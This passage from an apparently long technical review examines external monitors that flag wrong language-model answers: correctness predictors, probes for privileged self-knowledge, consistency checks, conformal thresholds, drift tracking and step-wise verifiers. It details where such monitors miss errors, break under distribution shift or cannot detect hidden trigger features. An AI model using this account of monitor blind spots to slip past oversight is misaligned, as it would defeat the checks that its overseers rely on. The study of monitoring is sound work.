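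The benchmark scores the model and its assessor as a pair because the assessor's accuracy alone can mislead. For example, an assessor can perfectly predict the errors of a model that always fails. But a more accurate model can be less safe if its failures are unpredictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night, so its operator can restrict it to daytime. The other fails less often overall, but at random.

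Their main measure is the predictably valid region, the largest share of questions the assessor can accept while keeping the error rate among accepted answers within a limit set by the user. In the ten-answer example from the first section, the wrong answers had the highest and fourth-highest alarm scores. With a limit of 15%, the region is 90%, because rejecting the highest-scoring answer leaves one error in nine. With a limit of 10%, the region is 60%, because the assessor has to reject the top four answers to remove the second error.

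Most of the 492 pairs performed close to chance, and only a few assessors reached an AUROC near 0.7. The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly. The best pairs had a good-sized region at an error tolerance of 20%, but it shrank drastically at 10%. Below 5%, the region was almost zero for every assessor.

A calculation shows why the region shrinks so fast. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

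| Errors tolerated among accepted answers | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.70 | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 24% | 67% |
| 5% | 3% | 42% |

An assessor with an AUROC of 0.70 can remove a few errors without rejecting many questions, but it cannot find many questions that the model is almost certain to get right. Xiao and colleagues' result, which they got by showing the predictor the answer, is closer to the 0.85 column.

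The misjudged questions suggest what an assessor learns. The assessor for GPT-4o was least confident about some very long questions, many about law or engineering, that the model answered correctly. It was most confident about some short, apparently simple questions that the model got wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these failures to the model and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. Even so, the monitor would have let the wrong answers through to the user.

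The researchers also applied the assessors, without retraining them, to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The regions were smaller, the probabilities were less accurate, and different pairs performed best. A change in the set of models may explain part of this, because the benchmark has no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o, the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro.

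### One predictor for many models

Since many questions are hard for every model, one model's record may help predict another's errors. Xiao and colleagues tested this by comparing a single predictor trained on the records of eight models with eight predictors each trained on one model's record. On MMLU, the shared predictor had the higher AUROC for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825.

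The shared predictor also had eight times as many examples to learn from. When the researchers let both kinds of predictor train for as long as it helped, the gap for Llama3.1-8B narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018. Much of what the predictor learns is not specific to any target, since the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847 when the researchers left the target's name out of the prompt and showed only the question and chosen option.

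A better ranking lets the user accept more answers at the same error rate. When Xiao and colleagues allowed errors in 5% of Llama3-70B's accepted answers, the shared predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained only on Llama. If these are percentage points, the user could accept 300 and 108 more answers per thousand questions, respectively.

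Llama's own confidence scores did badly because they were high for many wrong answers, which quickly used up the 5% allowance. Their AUROC was 0.584, compared with 0.849 for the shared predictor. But Llama wasn't trained to judge its answers, so this comparison doesn't show that its hidden layers lack the necessary information.

The shared predictor also worked on models that were not in its training records. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model. For Qwen3-32B, the two were almost equal, at 0.877 and 0.876. This is useful when a developer switches to a new model that has few graded answers.

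On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895). Its probabilities were much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA records reduced the error to 0.031. A monitor's ranking can therefore transfer to new questions more easily than its probabilities, though this was a fairly easy test because MMLU and TriviaQA both cover general knowledge.

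A model's past record may be a poor guide to its errors even within the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same data set. For example, a model might predict some answers in a survey well and others badly. The paper recommends checking a model on the exact task it will be used for.

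### Whether a model has private information about its errors

A model's hidden layers may contain information about whether its answers are correct that no outsider can obtain, which researchers call privileged knowledge. If there is a lot of it, external monitors will always be at a disadvantage, however good their records.

Xiao and colleagues trained copies of Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success. Given only the question, the Llama copy correctly predicted whether Llama would succeed in 77.6% of cases, and the Qwen copy did so in 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be just as accurate, which makes AUROC a more informative measure here.

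| Predictor | Llama, question only | Qwen, question only | Llama, with response | Qwen, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Copy of Qwen | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

The Qwen copy predicted better in every column, including those where Llama was the target. Its lead was large when the predictors were shown the responses, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5% of the exam correctly. They conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of whether their own answers are correct.

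In the question-only results, Qwen may have had a slight advantage in predicting itself. Its lead was 0.006 when the target was Llama and 0.031 when the target was Qwen. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, the two leads should be about equal. The difference could also be noise.

Showing that a model's internals predict its errors does not show that an external monitor couldn't predict them as well. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internals of six models and predicted with about 75% accuracy whether an answer was correct. They did not test a predictor that used another model, so the same information might have been available outside. They did compare the classifiers with asking the model how confident it was, which any customer can do. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the best internal classifier was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 63.4%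 for the model's stated confidence and 62.1% for always guessing the more common outcome.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests hide privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question, they recorded a model's hidden-layer values after it read the question but before it answered. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these values whether the target model would answer correctly.

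A self-probe uses the target model's own hidden-layer values, while an external probe uses those of a different model that has read the same question. An outsider can therefore build an external probe with any open model. Self-probes had no consistent advantage over external probes on the full sets of questions.

Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Someone who knew only which factual questions Llama got right could therefore predict Gemma's results with about 80% accuracy. An external probe can likewise use signs of another model's success to predict the target's results, without information from inside the target.

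To remove this help, the researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. Self-probes were now better in all nine combinations of a target and a factual set. Their average advantage was about 5%, but this is a share of the distance to a perfect score,

(A_self − A_external) / (1 − A_external),

where A is the AUROC. In a version of the test that included a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another source for external probes, the actual gains for the three targets were only 0.015 to 0.034. The largest was for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the reported figures imply a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53. The self-probe was better than the external probe but barely better than guessing.

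These scores are averages over layers, and some layers did better. Self-probes had no advantage on factual questions in the first layers. An advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew from there. At the best layer, the advantage for Gemma on TriviaQA was 0.081. Ashuach and colleagues think the signal reflects whether the model has retrieved the particular fact.

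The test may exaggerate the advantage of probing the target itself. The external probe learns from the full set of questions that signs of the other model's success usually mean the target will succeed too. On the selected questions those signs always mean the opposite, so what the probe has learned misleads it. Some of the gap may therefore come from this handicap rather than from extra information in the target. The researchers answer a related objection, that the selected questions are harder, by pointing out that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally.

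On mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed, perhaps because a problem's structure shows how hard it is. On factual questions, much of the useful information was also visible in the question itself. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. This fits the earlier evidence that language models do worse on rare facts, since an outsider can see that a question concerns an obscure person.

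How much a model's internals help predict its errors also depends on how good the outside signals already are. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden-layer values with information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the hidden layers raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, they added only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little left to gain on that task because the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

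### Signals in the first lines of reasoning

A model that reasons before answering produces more evidence for a monitor to use. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin trained a probe on the hidden-layer values from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

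Puzzle difficulty could explain much of this result. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin combined the token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of proof steps. One of the six was which option is correct, which a monitor wouldn't know. This combination scored 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the probe to the combination gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the hidden layers had added anything.

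To control for difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens of visible text did so in 72%. The hidden layers therefore contain a signal beyond difficulty, but an external monitor that can see the reasoning may obtain most of it. The same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on another version of the model.

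The probe's advantage is that it works early. After the model had answered each question four times, Kirin built a baseline from the answers' agreement, length and token probabilities, and from features of the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to reject.

### Asking the same question again

Any customer can measure how often a model's answers agree by sending it the same question several times in separate conversations. If three of five answers are "1912", the agreement is 0.6. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested this measure on a language model that runs on users' own devices, with five answers per question. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did far better than any signal from a single answer, but it requires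 running the model five times.

When a model's answers are numerical, a monitor can measure their spread. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* defines stability as one minus the ratio of the answers' standard deviation to their mean. Across four commercial models and the eight sports leagues, stability explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy, while the models' stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

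Much of that strong correlation is probably arithmetic. Suppose four of five answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low. Average accuracy falls from 100% to 94%, and stability falls from 100% to 86%. Whenever a model is mostly right, one bad answer lowers both figures. The dangerous cases are when all five answers are wrong in the same way. This happened with the least-covered leagues, where a model sometimes overestimated the number of games per season in all five answers.

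Such repeated errors also occur in stronger models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on several variants of the same questions, for instance with different wording or the options in another order. Questions with inconsistent answers had about 8.2 times the odds of an error. But Claude was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 8.2% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 4.6% to 6.4%, depending on the threshold for consistency. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants.

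A consistency check can miss most errors even when inconsistent answers have much higher odds of being wrong. Suppose a model answers 900 questions consistently and 100 inconsistently, and 5% of the consistent answers are wrong. If the odds of error are 8.2 times as high for inconsistent answers, about 30% of those are wrong. Rejecting all the inconsistent answers removes about 30 errors but leaves 45 in the accepted answers.

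Consistency may be least reliable on the hardest tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined agents that carry out multi-step tasks. In 61 cases an agent behaved consistently on a hard task, and graders marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were acceptable answers in a different form, leaving roughly 36 real failures.

*MortarBench* (2026) tried to measure how many errors are stable by giving models two sets of documents for each question about a mortgage application. Depending on the model, a mistake on the second set was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely if the model had made one on the first. The paper concludes that most errors come from fixed false beliefs, which repeating the question would not reveal.

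The ratio alone doesn't prove this. A model might guess on a tenth of questions, with a 50% chance of being wrong each time, and never err on the rest. It would then be 19 times as likely to miss a question in the second set if it had missed the corresponding question in the first than if it had answered that one correctly, even though every error is random. Repeating the question would expose many of this model's errors. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the model gives the same wrong answer again.

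A monitor can also put the same question to a different model. In the toxicity study, disagreement within a committee of models predicted errors best, but language models share many of their mistakes. Claude and GPT-5.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested both self-consistency and agreement between models, and found that neither was reliable enough on difficult exams to be the only basis for accepting an answer. It also found that some agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from a tendency to choose options in certain positions, so a monitor should shuffle the options between attempts.

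### Two readings of the evidence

If the first reading is right and models have no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, an external monitor loses nothing by lacking access to a model's internals. It would still miss errors on questions unlike those in its record, and wrong answers that it would also have given. A larger record and a more knowledgeable monitor could reduce both kinds of missed error, but access to the model's internals could not.

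On the second reading, privileged knowledge exists but is hard to detect because models mostly find the same questions difficult. A monitor then does well on average but badly where the target differs from other models. It accepts a wrong answer when most models can recall the fact but the target can't, and rejects a right answer when only the target can recall it. The target's own record helps if these lapses follow a pattern, such as weakness in one subject, but not if they are isolated gaps in memory.

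The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that a model has information about its own errors that an outside predictor lacks. Ashuach and colleagues found such a signal for facts, but it was weak, and their test may overstate it. For mathematics, the evidence fits better with no such signal. Xiao and colleagues tested their predictors on all questions together, so their results can't exclude a small one. Most of the benefit seen so far came from better records and stronger predictors.

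That balance could change for a model trained differently from its peers, such as one trained on a hospital's private notes. Its answers would probably match other models' answers less often, so their records would be less useful for predicting its errors. The balance could also differ for the leading commercial models. The studies that looked for private information used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot repeat them on closed models.

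## Where to set the alarm, and whether it holds when conditions change

A distance, a committee's disagreement or a correctness predictor's probability only ranks answers from least to most doubtful. Before a monitor can stop an answer, someone has to choose the threshold score at which it raises an alarm. How useful the alarm is depends on this threshold and on how often the model is wrong, neither of which affects the AUROC.

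### From a ranking to an alarm

Suppose a model answers 10,000 inputs and gets 5% of them wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the correct answers. It therefore flags 400 of the 500 errors and 950 of the 9,500 correct answers, so about 70% of its 1,350 alarms are false. The other 8,650 answers are accepted (86.5% coverage), and 100 of them are wrong, an error rate of about 1.2% compared with 5% without the monitor.

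The same monitor gives very different results for models with other error rates:

| Model's error rate | Answers flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,035 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1,350 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 67% | 5.3% |

As a model improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false, because the model makes fewer errors but gives about as many correct answers that can be flagged by mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer has to read about 26 flagged answers to find one error.

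Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of 0.93. At the original error rate of 5%, it offers these choices, among others:

| Correct answers flagged | Errors caught | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 97% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
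| 30% | 95% | 67% | 0.4% |

With real scores, detection can drop more abruptly as the threshold rises. *Vmem-φ* (2026) tests a monitor that detects sensor faults from the internal voltages of a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in pulses. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, the monitor caught every case of a fault called dropout and falsely flagged 2.8% of normal inputs. At the 99th percentile, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 0.8% of the dropout cases. It still caught every case of another fault, hot pixels.

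### Quantiles and target error rates

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the training scores. For example, a monitor that measures distance might reject any molecule more isolated than 95% of the training molecules. This method requires no graded answers, but it controls only how many familiar inputs the monitor rejects. It does not show how many of the rejected or accepted answers are wrong.

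With graded answers, a developer can aim for a particular error rate. Klingspohn and colleagues distinguish between limiting the overall error rate and limiting the local rate, the error rate at a given score. In the bell-curve example, the overall error rate among accepted answers is 1.2%, but the local rate just below the threshold is about 8%. The local rate is the better guide when each mistake has a known cost. Reviewing an answer with an 8% chance of error is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 13 times as much as a review.

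A threshold that meets the target on past answers may have done so by luck. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, allow for this by comparing the target with an upper confidence limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose the target is 10% and the developer wants 90% confidence. A threshold that accepts 100 graded answers passes with five errors and fails with six. With no errors, it needs at least 22 accepted answers to pass, or 230 if the target is 1%.

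Trying many thresholds on the same answers makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (*SHIFT-JEV*, 2026) therefore split the graded answers in half, using one half to propose thresholds and the other to test them, from the strictest to the most permissive. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the model answers nothing.

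### The conformal procedure

Conformal methods set a threshold from the ranks of past scores, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. To limit false alarms, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Choose ε, the largest acceptable share of correct answers that the monitor flags.
2. Collect n correct answers that played no part in building the model or the monitor, and compute their alarm scores.
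3. Find the largest whole number k for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.
4. Set the threshold at the (k + 1)th highest score, and flag any new answer that scores above it.

With 99 correct answers and a limit of 10%, k is 9, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Adding a new correct answer makes a ranking of 100. The monitor flags the new answer only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 10% chance of happening if every place is equally likely.

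The guarantee keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε on average over all the sets of past answers that the developer might have collected, but the rate can exceed ε for any one set. With 99 answers and ε set to 10%, the true rate typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stronger guarantee, in which the rate stays within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of such sets. This version gives a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

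Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch any errors. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet the 10% limit and catch about 10% of the errors. Developers can instead limit the share of errors that the monitor misses by applying the procedure to wrong answers. For a limit of 10%, they need at least nine wrong answers, so if the model errs 5% of the time, they have to grade about 180 answers. For a limit of 1%, they have to grade about 2,000.

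The conformal method gives the same guarantee with any alarm score, including a distance that an outsider computes. Klingspohn and colleagues point out that the method is more efficient when the score predicts errors better. A poor score therefore makes the monitor less useful.

The guarantee requires the old and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any sequence of scores. Every place in the ranking is then equally likely for a new answer. If new inputs are noisier than the old ones, correct answers may land near the top more often, causing the monitor to flag more than 10% of them.

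*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector of adversarial images that uses a network's hidden layers. The researchers set its threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs, and the rate on other ordinary photographs was 5.58%. The rate stayed close to 5% after mild changes in brightness and contrast, but the detector flagged too many harmless images after heavy pixelation or noise. Resetting the threshold using the altered images brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, but this requires first collecting suitable examples of the new conditions.

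The proportions of different kinds of input can also change, even if no new kind appears. Suppose the accepted answers to easy questions are wrong 5% of the time and those to hard questions 15%. With equal numbers of each, the error rate is 10%. If hard questions come to make up 80% of the accepted answers, it rises to 13%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed. When Salem and colleagues shifted the mixture of groups in their tests, a single threshold broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

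They then gave each group its own threshold, with groups defined by subject and difficulty. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of their three language models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the method either made these models decline every question or left some groups over the limit. The scores came from the models' own probabilities, but an external monitor could set separate thresholds in the same way. It would need enough graded answers in each group, and the study required at least 30.

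### Threats without examples

A monitor's most important job may be to catch failures that nobody foresaw, but there are no examples of these to help set its threshold. In 2024, Dang and colleagues tested how much this lack of examples matters. They used the same image collections, network architectures and nine types of threat as Guérin and colleagues, with four monitoring methods that read the network's hidden layers or class scores. For each of the 216 combinations, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images: familiar images alone, familiar images with examples of the threat the monitor would face, familiar images with examples of the other eight threats, and all of these together.

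Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the threat the monitor would later face and no other threats. Monitors did worse without examples of that threat, so studies that tune and test on the same threat probably overstate how well a monitor would perform against an unexpected one.

Dang and colleagues found that setting a monitor's threshold with examples of other threats did not help it handle a new one, and that using familiar images alone worked at least as well. The other threats ranged from odd-looking images that the network classified correctly to invisible changes that made it fail. This variety spread the monitor's scores for right and wrong answers so widely that the resulting threshold suited none of the threats.

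The measure used to tune the threshold also mattered. The researchers first maximised F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a threshold that rejected every test image. Such a threshold can score a high F1 when the model gets most of the tuning images wrong. If it gets 90% wrong, rejecting everything catches all the errors and 90% of the alarms are justified, for an F1 of 0.95. The geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted avoids this problem, because it is zero when the monitor accepts nothing. Thresholds tuned this way also balanced these two shares better than the customary rule of accepting 95% of correct answers.

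Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Saeed and colleagues studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. They set thresholds using familiar data and two practice shifts, then tested them on different shifts with a target error rate of 10%. With a score learned from several signs of uncertainty, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model and method. It exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests with the model's top probability, using a threshold set in the same way, and in 9 to 14 with a conformal method that answers only when a single option remains plausible. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that nobody has seen.

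Saeed and colleagues left distance from the reference data out of their score because a monitor with only two practice shifts to learn from learns that models are usually wrong on distant inputs. That was true of some later shifts, such as a banking task with 77 possible intents, but not of an easy set of requests that looked unfamiliar, or of knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the models confidently got wrong. Using distance to choose between thresholds, rather than as part of the score, made little difference.

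Thresholds sometimes transfer well to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds using one collection of long factual answers and applied them to another. Error rates were worse than on the original collection but stayed broadly in line with the targets. Both collections test factual writing, so the shift between them may have been fairly mild.

At the other extreme, no threshold helps. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested language models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, the model made errors in 34.3% of all sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% it was most confident about. On the text that differed most from the familiar text, it made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no score could separate a usefully large group of correct sentences from the rest.

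### Following error over time without labels

Even if a monitor cannot judge single answers reliably, it may show that a model is getting worse overall. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (August 2026) tested this on two simple text classifiers in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. One predicted which messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine would be forwarded most, and the other predicted which Reddit posts about climate would be popular. The researchers trained the first on messages from January 2026 and the second on posts from 2019, then applied both to later periods without retraining.

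The Telegram model's error rose from 0.13 in January to 0.35 in May, and the Reddit model's from 0.15 in 2019 to 0.35 in 2023. A competence score that used no labels from the later periods tracked the rise, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit.

Shakhovska and colleagues describe a monitor with three signals. The first, input drift, measures how easily a separate classifier can distinguish new texts from those of the first period. It is external because it needs only the texts. The other two are the model's uncertainty and the stability of its explanations (how much weight it gives to each feature), and both require access to the model. The main text describes a weighted combination of all three, but the supplementary table behind the two correlations lists only the model's average uncertainty, so the correlations are not evidence for an external monitor.

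The paper gives the external signal separately for Telegram, beside the errors:

| Month | Input drift | Model's uncertainty | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.20 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| February | 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| March | 0.75 | 0.247 | 0.275 |
| April | 0.65 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| May | 0.57 | 0.242 | 0.346 |

Input drift also has a rank correlation of 0.60 with error across the months. Both signals peaked in March, but the error kept rising.

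Each correlation comes from only five periods. Five periods in random order would reach 0.60 about 17% of the time and 0.90 about 4% of the time. The error also rose in every period on both sites, so ranking the periods by date alone would have given a correlation of 1. A harder test would include periods in which the model's error fell.

The researchers also used competence estimates to reject individual answers. On Telegram, the error was 0.29 when they accepted every answer, 0.23 when they accepted the 70% with the highest estimates, and 0.19 when they accepted only the top half. Even 0.19 was above the January level of 0.13. On Reddit, accepting the top 70% reduced the error from 0.32 to 0.27.

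The paper also proves that tests run before a model goes into service cannot distinguish two models that differ only in their response to a feature absent from the tests, such as an attacker's trigger phrase. In a constructed example, both models were 82% accurate in testing. When the feature appeared, one stayed at 82% and the other fell to 41%. No threshold based on the test results could have separated them. The proof does not cover monitors that watch live inputs, which might detect the new feature when it appears.

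An external monitor can also track how often the model gives each answer. If a classifier usually labels a quarter of news articles as sport and suddenly labels half of them that way, something has changed. A test of this kind by Saeed and colleagues detected 95–99% of changes in how often each label was the correct one, which monitors based on confidence or distance missed. The test detects a change in the mix of labels, but someone still has to check whether the model is making more mistakes.

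Many changes are harmless. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studied a monitor that requests a correct label whenever the inputs look different. After a harmless change, it kept requesting almost every label. Another version adopted the new inputs as its reference once enough labels had shown that the error rate was acceptable, and it eventually requested fewer than 1%. In the cases tested, updating the reference did not delay alarms about harmful changes.

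### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks once a day, or at every step of a robot's movement, has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per check. Successive checks usually resemble one another, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than this, but it rarely stops growing.

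Standard statistical tests assume someone looks at the data once. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) monitored simulated clinical trials for signs that participants were not behaving as predicted. A t-test recomputed as data arrived raised a false alarm in 46% of trials where nothing was wrong, compared with 2% for a method designed for continuous checking.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes such a rule for a model's error rate. The monitor calculates an upper limit U₀ on the original error rate and a lower limit Lₜ on the average error rate since the model went into service. It raises an alarm when

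Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance.

The lower limit is loose enough to hold at all checks at once, with a chosen probability, so checking often does not invalidate it. The basic version needs correct labels for some of the new inputs.

Fewer false alarms usually mean slower detection. *KAISEN* (2026) monitored clinical risk models for growing differences in performance between patients with different kinds of insurance. At one setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial changes after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. In another group of patients, a stricter setting raised no false alarms, but the paper warns that a faulty model then scores patients for longer before anyone notices.

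In robotics, a monitor that ranks steps almost perfectly can still be a nuisance. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied a robot policy called OpenVLA. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. A monitor that used the network's hidden layers separated steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. An external monitor, which checked whether slightly shifted images led to different movements, scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

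Mahato and Ren then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with clean images. On those runs, the hidden-layer monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 runs with clean images in the main test. The AUROC is probably too high, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of covered.

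One way to limit the buildup of false alarms over a run is to set the threshold using whole runs. *TMT* (2026), a monitor for hidden triggers in robot policies, records the highest score in each normal run and sets the threshold just above the 99th percentile of those scores. Each run then counts once, however long it is. *ReAP* (2026) also lets the threshold vary during a run, because scores can rise at difficult moments even when the robot succeeds. It compares setting a separate limit for each moment with using a single conformal band intended to contain an entire successful run.

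Schirmer and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. A second model, the verifier, scores each step of an answer for safety or correctness, and the monitor stops the answer the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. The conformal procedure uses the lowest step score from each correct past answer, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole answer.

They tested this on mathematics problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, with a false-alarm limit of 20% the monitor caught about 75% of Claude's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's. If it used the whole 20% allowance, the results for 1,000 solutions would be:

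| Model | Flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 255 | 29% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 644 | 92% | 42% |

The two monitors have nearly the same detection and false-alarm rates, but most of Claude's alarms are false and a large share of Mistral's accepted answers are wrong.

The external verifier worked better than the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the verifier caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the probabilities caught about 50%. The choice of verifier matters a lot. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, a verifier trained for the task caught almost all harmful outputs in one dataset, while a general-purpose safety model caught only 32% of harmful conversations in another. A more complicated method that used the history of scores caught 54% of those conversations, but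 later on average.

A threshold set on whole answers also depends on their length. If users start requesting longer solutions than those in the past data, each correct answer has more steps at which its score can fall below the threshold. The false-alarm rate can then exceed the limit even if the verifier remains as accurate on each step.
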